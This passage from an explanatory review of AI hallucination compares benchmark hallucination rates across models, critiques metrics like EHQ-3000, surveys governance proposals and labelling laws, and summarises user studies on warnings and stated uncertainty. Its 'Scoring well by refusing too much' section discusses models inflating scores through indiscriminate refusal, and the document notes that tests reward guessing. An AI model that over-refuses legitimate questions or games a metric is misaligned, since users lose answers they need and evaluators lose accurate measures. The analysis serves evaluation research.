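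| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | Between about 65% and 79% | 59% | About 12–21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

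The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects its rank as the second most accurate model, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it misses far fewer questions. The Gemini models give both the fewest wrong answers and the fewest correct ones.

The rate also depends on the effort setting. On the leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a buyer who wants the lower rate has to run the model at medium effort.

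Whether caution is worth the right answers it loses depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon, and 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If it instead subtracted three points for each wrong answer, as under the 75% confidence threshold in the previous section, Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6.

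A developer can sometimes reduce guessing without giving up accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to about 19%.

### Why published rates disagree

Hallucination rates are comparable only if they come from the same version of the same test. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the older AA-Omniscience to 4% on version 1.1, although its accuracy barely changed. Corrections to faulty questions may partly explain the drop. A wrong answer key makes right answers count as hallucinations, and a few of these make a large difference to the rate of a model that has few real ones. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, which guesses far more, fell only from 51% to 50%.

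Developers' own figures can differ even more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. A different denominator can't explain the whole gap between 2% and 51%, because Astra got about 19% of all AA-Omniscience questions wrong. OpenAI must also have used different questions or conditions. Both sets of figures show Astra hallucinating less than its predecessor.

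HKU Business School ranks models by hallucination, but its definition also includes failures to follow instructions and even formatting errors. Under that definition, a model could improve its score by formatting its replies correctly, without inventing fewer facts.

A buyer who looks only at a combined ranking will see little of this. In the firm's Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience carries 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination carries 5%. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50% to 10% therefore adds two points to the index, the same as raising its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

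### EHQ-3000

AA-Omniscience finds the limits of a model's knowledge by asking hard questions and seeing which ones it misses. Şenol and colleagues instead wrote 3,000 questions that a model should have little or no means of answering, to measure the epistemic honesty discussed earlier. There are 750 of each type:

- Fabricated entities: questions about people, places, organisations and works that do not exist.
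- Events after the model's training data ends.
- Obscure but true facts, which the model has probably not learned.
- Documents with a gap: the model receives a short document in which the one passage that answers the question has been blanked out.

Software sorts the replies into the four classes described earlier, which give three sub-scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Restraint (EHQ₁) = (abstentions + hedged answers) / all replies
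- Avoiding false assertions (EHQ₂) = 1 − (unhedged wrong answers / all replies)
- Calibration (EHQ₃) = 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right

For calibration, the researchers ask the model how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. They sort its unhedged answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a model gives 100 unhedged answers at 90% confidence and 30 are right, the gap is 60 points and the score is 0.40. The overall Epistemic Honesty Quotient is

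EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

The weights are the researchers' own judgement that an unhedged falsehood does the most harm.

The sub-scores for restraint and for avoiding false assertions overlap because both fall whenever a model gives an unhedged wrong answer. They differ only by the share of unhedged right answers. That share is zero for fabricated entities and documents with a gap, where no right answer exists or is available. It was 4.8% for recent events and 23.6% for obscure facts. Across the models, the two sub-scores had a correlation of 0.99. Together they make up three quarters of the composite, which therefore counts nearly the same thing twice, though dropping either one moved no model by more than two places in the ranking.

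Şenol and colleagues ran the test in August 2026 and analysed 14 models. Composite scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and four Claude models took the top four places. GPT-4o mini gave an unhedged wrong answer to 65% of the questions, compared with 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The panel included four pairs of older and newer models from the same family.

| Older → newer model | Restraint | Avoiding false assertions | Calibration | Composite |
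|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, by 0.052 on average. Four pairs are too few for statistical significance, because all four would improve by chance one time in 16, or one time in eight if four declines would also have counted as a finding.

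Except in the Llama pair, nearly all of the gain in the average score came from better calibration, and the newer models were hardly more restrained. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more unhedged wrong answers than Claude 4 Sonnet (16% against 13%), but its stated confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. Buyers whose software asks for a confidence figure and uses it to filter answers would benefit, while people who only read the answers would be slightly worse off.

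A buyer who plans to use retrieval should look at the question types separately, because a model that refuses to describe an imaginary institute may still make up a figure that is missing from a contract. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated entities but first on documents with missing information. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fabricated entities but eleventh on those documents.

The scores have two weaknesses. The models had to answer without search, tools or written-out reasoning, which many products now use. The sorting software also makes mistakes. Two people who classified 560 of the replies by hand agreed well with each other, but on average they found about 14 points more restraint than the software had. This gap was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the rest, which raised their relative scores. They still took the top four places under the human labels,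 so the broad ranking looks sound, but the exact scores aren't very reliable.

### Error rates in ordinary use

Most chatbot users want to know how often it will mislead them on the topic they ask about. A field test measures this by asking the questions users would ask and counting every wrong answer. Suppose testers ask a chatbot for 100 voter registration deadlines and it gets 12 wrong. It learned five outdated deadlines in training, took four from old web pages, misread a current page twice, and made one up.

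The 12% error rate combines errors from different causes that the laboratory tests try to separate, and the invented deadline accounts for only one percentage point of it. Separating these causes would require tracing every wrong answer to its source, much as citation auditors do.

An election official doesn't need that breakdown to decide whether to warn voters, and the pooled figure is arguably better for a regulator concerned with harm. The pooled figure is less useful for deciding what a developer should have done differently.

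### Scoring well by refusing too much

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, and some very small models come close to that. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 8%, and on the older version Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. Models of this size store relatively few facts, so they have to decline many questions to keep their rates this low.

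If a regulator required every model to have a hallucination rate below 10%, LFM3-1.7B would pass and Claude Fable 5.2 would fail, even though Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon would pass at medium effort and fail at high effort. A developer whose model failed could comply by training it to refuse more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly.

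The net score is harder to exploit, because a model that refuses every question earns no points for right answers and scores zero. But when AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero, so a program that always refused would have nearly matched them.

EHQ-3000 is more vulnerable to indiscriminate refusal because it contains almost no questions that a model should answer. A model that refused all 3,000 would have no composite score, because calibration can't be calculated without answers. But a model that refused 2,999 and answered the other one correctly with 100% confidence would score 0.9999.

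Şenol and colleagues partly addressed this problem by restoring the missing passage in 259 of the documents and asking the same questions again. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the passage was missing and answered 99.2% correctly when it was restored, which suggests they were responding to the missing information rather than refusing everything. The other three question types had no such control, so a high score on fabricated entities could still come partly from a general reluctance to answer.

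The acceptable amount of refusal depends on the use. A chatbot that sent every voter to the local election office would be dull but safe, whereas a research assistant would be useless if it only told people to go to the library. One way to measure the loss is to tell a model to guess on the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. By that measure, most of GPT-5-mini's refusals in the experiment described earlier were justified, since only about one in ten of its extra guesses was right.

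## Governance frameworks that divide responsibility among developers, users and regulators

A developer can make a model more cautious, but the right amount of caution depends on where people use it, which the developer often doesn't know. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose. The developer trained the model in a way that rewards guessing, the hospital supplied an outdated leaflet, the nurse didn't check the dose, and no regulator required anyone to check it. Any of the four could have prevented the error, so each can blame the others.

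Several writers therefore treat hallucination as a problem of the whole process, from training data to reader, and divide the work of preventing it among the people involved. Their proposals overlap a good deal and differ mainly in how much of this work they assign to users.

### Four failures and four remedies

Xu and Hu start from actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour and others developed in the 1980s. The theory describes society as networks of people and things, such as texts, machines and laws, that influence one another. Its central concept is "translation", the process of aligning different actors' aims, which can fail.

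Xu and Hu regard hallucination as a failed translation. The network is supposed to spread accurate knowledge, but training data contain old prejudices, algorithms are designed to produce plausible text, and users ask questions with false premises. Xu and Hu write mainly about science communication and identify four failures, each with a remedy.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy | Who would act |
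|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Training text includes outdated and pseudo-scientific claims | Certified collections of checked text, with a blockchain record of sources and revisions | Research institutes, learned societies, developers |
| Correction | Users have no effective way to report errors, and updating a model takes weeks or months | Rewards for reporting errors, expert review of the reports, a shared database of known hallucinations | Users, experts, developers |
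| Translation | Simplifying expert knowledge loses detail, and models mix old theories with current ones | Experts revise AI drafts, and software checks the simple version against the original | Experts, developers |
| Responsibility | Developers blame data suppliers, and platforms blame users | Laws and industry rules on each party's duties, watermarks, disclosure of models' limits | Legislators, developers, platforms |

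The first remedy, certified text, would mostly prevent copied errors. In the library example, it would stop a model from learning the misprinted "five" but would do little to stop it from inventing "six". Kalai and colleagues showed that even error-free training text does not prevent every error. The blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, could show who added a claim and when, but it would preserve false claims as well as true ones.

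A database of known hallucinations looks more useful, at least for common questions. It would help less with obscure facts, because the next user will probably ask about one that nobody has reported.

Xu and Hu treat data and algorithms as actors alongside people when diagnosing the problem, but in their remedies only people can bear responsibility. They describe this as moving from symmetric analysis to asymmetric governance. The change is sensible, since a dataset cannot pay a fine, but it means the theory contributes least to the most disputed question, which is how to divide the blame. Identifying everyone who influenced the nurse's answer does not settle that question, and Xu and Hu leave it to legislation.

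Their definition of knowledge hallucination, fluent content that does not match the facts, also covers ordinary error, such as a model fluently repeating a newspaper's misprint. Three of the four failures could just as well affect a printed encyclopaedia, which can have poor sources, slow corrections and oversimplified articles.

### When readers stop judging for themselves

Cao Yongping is less concerned with false answers than with people's readiness to accept them. Cao describes hallucination as a "cognitive transgression" (认知僭越), in which an AI system goes beyond its role as a tool and takes over deciding what counts as true. The essay mainly blames the people who gradually give up that judgement.

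Cao Yongping therefore argues that lowering the hallucination rate is not enough. An invented example shows how the argument could work. If a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and its users, who know it is unreliable, check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those, two wrong answers get past them. A better model gets only 4 wrong, but its users have come to trust it and check only 30%, so about 2.8 get past them. The essay gives no figures, so it leaves open whether people relax this much in practice.

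Its recommendations fall under three headings:

- Technical: developers attach evidence to answers, state how uncertain they are, and make the model's reasoning open to inspection.
- Institutional: independent auditors publish the types, frequency and social effects of hallucinations. High-risk fields require human review, and expert committees assess high-risk systems before release.
- Cultural: schools and public bodies teach people to question AI output, and scholars from the humanities take part in designing and reviewing models.

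Cao Yongping also criticises existing law, including the EU AI Act, for relying on risks that regulators can foresee and on a clear division of duties. When a hallucination causes harm, the developer can plead that the model is a black box, and the user can blame its design. Cao proposes tracing responsibility from the harm but does not work out how a court should divide the damages.

Cao Yongping cites 2024 work by Pak and colleagues for the claim that politeness makes people much less alert to hallucinations, but the title of that work, "Polite AI Mitigates User Susceptibility to AI Hallucinations", suggests the opposite.

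### Misinformation without intent

Shao's commentary *New sources of inaccuracy* places hallucination within research on misinformation, which Shao defines broadly as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. Hallucination differs from most human misinformation because no intent, belief or motive lies behind the particular falsehood.

Shao divides the problem into supply (how systems produce hallucinations) and demand (how people interpret and pass them on). The supply side has three layers of defence: the training data, the training process and the checks on output. Shao compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error reaches the user when the holes line up. Outsiders can sometimes find weaknesses in the training data and output checks by testing a model, but they have little access to the training process, so Shao asks developers for more transparency.

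The commentary's demand-side proposals cover society, groups and individuals. Regulators would set standards for particular fields, groups would combine human and automated checks, and individuals would learn to write clearer prompts, with help from better-designed interfaces.

Shao argues that fact-checking and similar measures are insufficient because they often assume an intentional communicator. This seems only partly right, since a fact-checker can compare a claim with the evidence without knowing who made it or why. But measures that need an author, such as penalties for people who repeatedly spread falsehoods, have nobody to act on when a model generated the claim. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of intent. One correction can reach many of the thousands of people who may see a false post, but a chatbot may give its false answer to a single user.

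Users may also not know that they have AI output to check. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% recognised that they had. A division of responsibility that relies on users to verify AI output would fail for many of those who did not recognise it.

Shao calls the framework provisional and in need of testing, and accepts that supply and demand overlap. For example, a user who asks why a fictional treaty failed helps produce the answer.

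### Worry without checking

For *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucination, media coverage, government performance and their own behaviour. The study builds on the social amplification of risk framework, which holds that media and institutions can strengthen or weaken people's sense of a danger.

Yao and Xi found that users who perceived more hallucination tended to see more media hype about it, and that seeing more hype was associated with a stronger sense of risk and a greater intention to share information. They also tested whether perceived hallucination was linked to perceived risk through a belief that government was handling the problem badly. That belief had no direct association with perceived risk, and an association appeared only when they took into account how much control people felt they had over their own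 behaviour. Neither perceived hype nor the belief about government was associated with more checking.

That last result gives some reason to doubt that alarming users will make them careful, but a survey of this kind cannot establish cause and effect. People who already worry about AI may notice more errors and remember more alarming headlines, in which case their worry would lead them to perceive more hallucination. The answers also record what people believed and intended, not how many hallucinations they actually met or whether they later checked anything. Testing whether a warning changes behaviour requires an experiment in which only some users see it.

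### Matching tolerance to the use

Yu, Jin and Su want people to decide how much hallucination to accept for each task. In a newsroom, they would set the model's temperature low for writing and publishing reports, where an error could make readers lose trust in the paper. They would allow a higher temperature for finding story ideas, where an odd suggestion might be useful and an editor can discard the bad ones.

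The principle is sound, but temperature is a poor way to apply it. As the Nobel example showed, a low temperature makes a model repeat its most probable answer, which may be wrong. Requiring an editor to find a source for every factual claim before publication would protect a newsroom better.

Yu and colleagues also see possible benefits in hallucination. They argue that people would grow mentally lazy if models were always right, and that errors push users to think critically. Errors can have this effect only when users notice them, and Yao and Xi's respondents did not report more checking when they perceived more risk.

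Under this proposal, users would do much of the work by learning to write better prompts, adjust settings and question the results. But Yu and colleagues warn that hallucination may widen social divisions, because skilled users can spot and correct errors that mislead everyone else. If they are right, relying on users' skill would give the least protection to the people who need it most. That is a good reason to make the developer or the organisation deploying the model responsible for safe default settings.

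A proposal for Chinese public authorities shows how an institution could set the tolerance instead. In *Categorized Regulation of Large-scale Model Hallucinations In Legal Scenarios*, Feng Yujun and Shen Hongyi (2026) interviewed people about these authorities' use of models and found invented or wrong statutes, wrong facts, and errors in applying the law to the facts. They then tested models on drink-driving cases as the police, prosecutors and courts would handle them, and found the hallucinations concentrated at one or two decision points.

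Feng and Shen propose sorting uses into high, medium and low risk according to whether the output settles someone's rights and how much discretion the decision involves. The risk level would determine what an authority does before using a model, how it supervises the model, and who is responsible for errors afterwards. The drink-driving tests support part of this design, because a reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the one or two points where errors cluster. The tests did not examine whether the three stages would reduce errors.

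### Responsibility as a game

Dividing up duties does not ensure that anyone carries them out. Yan, Zhang and Wei (2026), in *Evolutionary Game-based Analysis of Responses to Hallucinations in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examine the incentives with a three-player mathematical model. Language models answer honestly or not, users actively give feedback or not, and regulators actively oversee or not. The language model stands in for its developer, who bears the costs in practice.

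An evolutionary game doesn't assume that players calculate perfectly. It follows whole populations, in which a strategy spreads if it pays better than the alternative. If *x* is the share of developers whose models answer honestly, the usual equation for its change over time is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff from honesty − payoff from dishonesty)

Similar equations cover users and regulators. The payoffs reflect rewards for users who give feedback, penalties for models that break the rules, and benefits from cooperation.

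Yan and colleagues found that "under reasonable parameters" the system can settle into a state in which models answer honestly, users give feedback and regulators provide oversight. Models and regulators move toward this state faster when users are more willing to give feedback at the start. Users respond most to rewards, while penalties firmly constrain the models. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend stronger incentives for feedback, better technology for regulators and closer coordination.

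How much weight these results can bear depends on the word "reasonable". A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Suppose honesty costs a developer 5 units, because careful testing is expensive and cautious models lose some customers. A dishonest developer pays a fine of 6 if the regulator is active and loses 4 in reputation if users report errors. With a share *y* of regulators active and a share *z* of users reporting,

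advantage of honesty = 6*y* + 4*z* − 5

If half the regulators are active and 60% of users report errors, the advantage is 3 + 2.4 − 5 = +0.4, and honesty spreads. If only 40% of users report errors, the advantage is −0.4, and honesty declines. If honesty costs 11 units, the advantage is always negative, because the fine and the lost reputation add up to at most 10.

Once every developer is honest, an active regulator has nobody to fine. If oversight costs 2 units and brings the regulator no other benefit, regulators will stop, and the advantage of honesty will fall to −1 even if every user reports errors. A gain of 3 units in public credibility would keep regulators active, but a gain of 1 would not, so the result depends on the value the modeller chooses for that gain.

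Yan and colleagues' result therefore shows that a good outcome is possible, but not that any country is heading for it. Finding that out would require measuring what honesty costs developers, how often users report errors and how likely a fine is.

Two assumptions are doubtful for hallucination in particular. The first is that a developer can simply choose honesty as a strategy. In Moon's experiments, small models largely ignored a stated confidence threshold even after some training, which suggests that a willing developer may still fail. The second is that active user feedback makes models more honest. Users can report only the errors they notice, and they may rate an invented reference highly if it pleases them. Paying for more feedback could then reward the hallucinations that are hardest to spot.

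### Similar games, different advice

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies much the same basic set-up of government regulators, AI companies and users to misinformation in general, so the set-up is not specific to hallucination.

Games of this type can also lead to conflicting advice. *Research on Collaborative Governance with Generative Artificial Intelligence in Disinformation* (2024) models the government, AI providers and users, and finds that governance works better when government penalties fall mainly on users. In that game, users react more to penalties from providers than to those from the government. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, would reward users and treat the regulator's penalties as the firm constraint on models. The difference may come partly from the subject. People who use AI to produce disinformation are responsible for it,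 but a user who receives a hallucination is usually its victim, so it would make little sense to fine a nurse for a dose that a chatbot invented.

The role of trust is just as unsettled. In *Trust AI regulation* (2025), effective regulation and safer development follow when users trust AI only if regulators do their job well, provided regulation is not too expensive. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) placed language models in the roles of developers, regulators and users. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the players in the purely mathematical game, and conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse. Trust could also vary with the language model used, so these simulations are a weak guide to how people would behave.

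*Trust or Check?* (2026) comes closest to the problem Cao Yongping describes. It defines trust as reduced monitoring and examines repeated interactions between users and AI companies. Under some conditions, the incentives on both sides let companies shift more and more risk onto their users. After a hundred good answers, a user has less reason to check the next one, and a company that knows this has a weaker incentive to prevent rare errors.

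### Which remedies are specific to hallucination

Most of these proposals would work equally well against the newspaper's misprint, which suggests they are not specific to hallucination. The table compares the main ones, with one addition from Kalai and colleagues.

| Remedy | Specific to hallucination? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training text | No, mainly prevents copied errors | No trial by Xu and Hu; errors can survive clean data |
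| Rewards for reporting errors | No | Simulation by Yan and colleagues |
| Rules dividing liability | No | No trial in these proposals |
| Human review in high-risk uses | No | No trial in these proposals; Feng and Shen's tests show where to look |
| Lower temperature for factual work | Partly, reduces unlucky picks but repeats a wrong favourite | No trial by Yu and colleagues |
| Evidence attached to each claim | Partly, exposes inventions but may lend support to a copied error | No trial by Cao Yongping or by Xu and Hu |
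| Stated uncertainty and abstention | Yes, aimed at answers without a basis | Experiments on models, with mixed results |
| Tests that penalise wrong answers | Yes, removes a reward for guessing | Experiments on four frontier models |

A general remedy such as human review can still be useful, since it could catch both copied and invented errors. But a regulator who wants to reduce guessing could spend heavily on certified data and complaint systems without changing the incentive to guess.

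The proposals of Xu and Hu, Cao Yongping, Shao, and Yu and colleagues do not include the last remedy in the table. It would require action from the people who design tests and run leaderboards, whom the usual division into developers, users and regulators tends to overlook. They could start deducting points for wrong answers without waiting for a new law or for users to change their habits.

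## Disclosure through labels, warnings and stated uncertainty

Governance proposals often call for disclosure, but the word covers four different messages. A chatbot that answers questions about the town library could carry any of them:

- Origin: "An AI system wrote this text."
- General fallibility: "This chatbot can make mistakes."
- Doubt about one answer: "Perhaps six branches, but I'm not sure."
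- Track record: "In a test of 3,000 questions, this model answered 12% wrongly."

A track record can help a buyer choose between models, but a user deciding which answers to check needs to know how uncertain each answer is.

### Labels for machine-made text

An origin label goes on true and false answers alike. If a chatbot answers "four" to one user and "six" to another, both answers carry the same label.

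The label may still change how people read. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged medical advice more critically when it carried an AI label than when it came from a human expert, even if the content was identical. People who react this way are as suspicious of good advice as of bad. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports mixed results from studies of how disclosure affects perceived accuracy.

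The European Union's labelling rules are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Kovalchuk (2026) sets out the main duties in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark synthetic content in a form that software can read. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

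An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable shortly before these duties began. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, while newer systems had to comply from the start. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extension did not cover the other transparency duties. All of the duties have therefore applied since 2 December.

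None of these duties depends on whether the content is true. A provider can comply while its chatbot invents court cases, as long as users know it is a chatbot and the text carries the required mark. The duties address deception about who or what produced the text. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes their aim as helping people recognise AI systems and AI-made content, which reduces the risk of deception.

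Article 50 comes closest to addressing accuracy in an exemption for deployers, who need not label a text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027.

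China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata. Online platforms must check the metadata and tag posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected AI-generated. The tags show how certain the platform is that AI generated a post, not whether the post is accurate, so an invented court case would comply if it had the right labels.

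*Regulating hallucination risks in large language models across their lifecycle* (Linyi Xu, 2026), a University of Glasgow law thesis, compares the two systems more broadly. It finds that both treat hallucination as one AI risk among others and that neither has developed a legal response specific to it.

### Published hallucination rates

Developers publish some track records in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about real people. The older model o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right and more wrong ones.

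On those figures, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. The gap is wider under the hallucination rate defined earlier. Assuming the models abstained on the remaining questions, o3 gave wrong answers to 33 of the 41 questions per 100 that it did not answer correctly (80%), and o1 to 16 of 53 (30%).

The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, uses different measures again. It reports that the reasoning version's share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower than o3's, and that 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. An error rate per claim is usually lower than a rate per response. If a response makes ten claims and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

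A percentage reduction in hallucinations also leaves out the rate that remains. So does OpenAI's statement, quoted in *New sources of inaccuracy*, that GPT-5 is "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models. As the conflicting rates for GPT-6 Astra showed, even a precise figure is hard to use unless the buyer knows which questions were asked, how hallucination was defined, how often the model declined to answer and whether it could search the web.

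### A warning on every answer

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. The table compares three ways of placing a warning. In the last row, the hypothetical model's confidence is reliable enough that its 20 warnings cover 8 of the 10 errors.

| Where the warning appears | Wrong answers among those with a warning | Wrong answers among those without | Errors found in 20 checks |
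|---|---|---|---|
| On all 100 answers | 10 of 100 (10%) | None to compare | About 2 |
| On 20 answers picked at random | About 2 of 20 (10%) | About 8 of 80 (10%) | About 2 |
| On the 20 least confident answers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 |

With a warning on every answer, the user has no better idea of where to look than with no warning at all.

Such a warning can still be useful, because it may prompt people to draw on what they already know. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 419 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle invention and six contained an obvious one. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white. The subtle version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the obvious version changed it to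 neon green and added that space agencies were keeping it secret.

About half the participants saw a notice with every answer warning that the answer might contain inaccurate information. All participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as spotting an invention.

| Type of answer | Average rating, without → with warning | Inventions spotted, without → with warning |
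|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 → 4.00 | Not applicable |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25% → 32% |
| Obvious invention | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48% → 57% |

The warning made people more sceptical of the invented answers without lowering their opinion of the true ones. This is better than one might expect from the arithmetic above, and it counters the concern that a general warning makes people distrust every answer.

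But the notice was the same every time, so the extra detections must have come from the readers' own judgment. These were general-knowledge questions, and some of the inventions were absurd. Someone asking about an obscure court case would have much less knowledge to help them spot an invention. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was more often warranted than it would be on a good current chatbot. Even so, warned readers failed to mark down 68% of the subtle inventions.

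The warning also did not change how often people liked or shared the inventions. Across both groups, participants liked 52% of the subtle inventions and 34% of the obvious ones. This supports the earlier worry that user feedback can reward invention.

### Doubt about a particular answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran one of the first large experiments on stating uncertainty within an AI's answer. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

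One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In two other groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was right. A fourth group worked without AI. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

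| Group | All questions | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

The first-person wording raised accuracy by about 9 points. The gain from the impersonal wording was smaller and not statistically significant. People without AI did at least as well as any group with it, partly because 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those whose AI answers expressed no uncertainty. Because the system was wrong half the time, the study is a fair test of what happens when people rely on a bad answer, but not of AI in general.

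The experiment placed doubt at random, so it doesn't show what well-placed doubt could do. The separate results for answers with and without doubt allow a rough estimate. Participants would have got about 72% right if the first-person doubt had appeared on exactly the four wrong answers, and about 66% if it had appeared on exactly the four right ones. The same method gives 69% for random placement, a little below the figure in the table because the researchers fitted a different statistical model. Placement would therefore have changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but these participants had no chance to learn that doubt could signal a wrong answer.

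The exact wording of a statement of confidence can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. A developer who converts a model's confidence into phrases therefore has to test how readers interpret each one.

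### What the model knows and what the reader infers

A model may have a useful confidence signal that readers never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, in experiments with 301 participants. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants could not see.

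The score used to compare them is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The three models scored between 75% and 78%, but readers of their ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%.

Longer explanations made matters slightly worse, because they raised readers' confidence without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, which weakens the case for having a model always explain itself.

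In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then kept only the readers' estimates for which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this simulation, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. A live system that matched its wording to its confidence might produce a different result, because readers could learn from the consistent pattern.

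However, participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's rejected answers would have been right in 39%. They could sense that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Kim, Liao and colleagues had let their participants search the web, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because stated uncertainty is most useful to readers who can check an answer elsewhere.

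### When stated uncertainty helps

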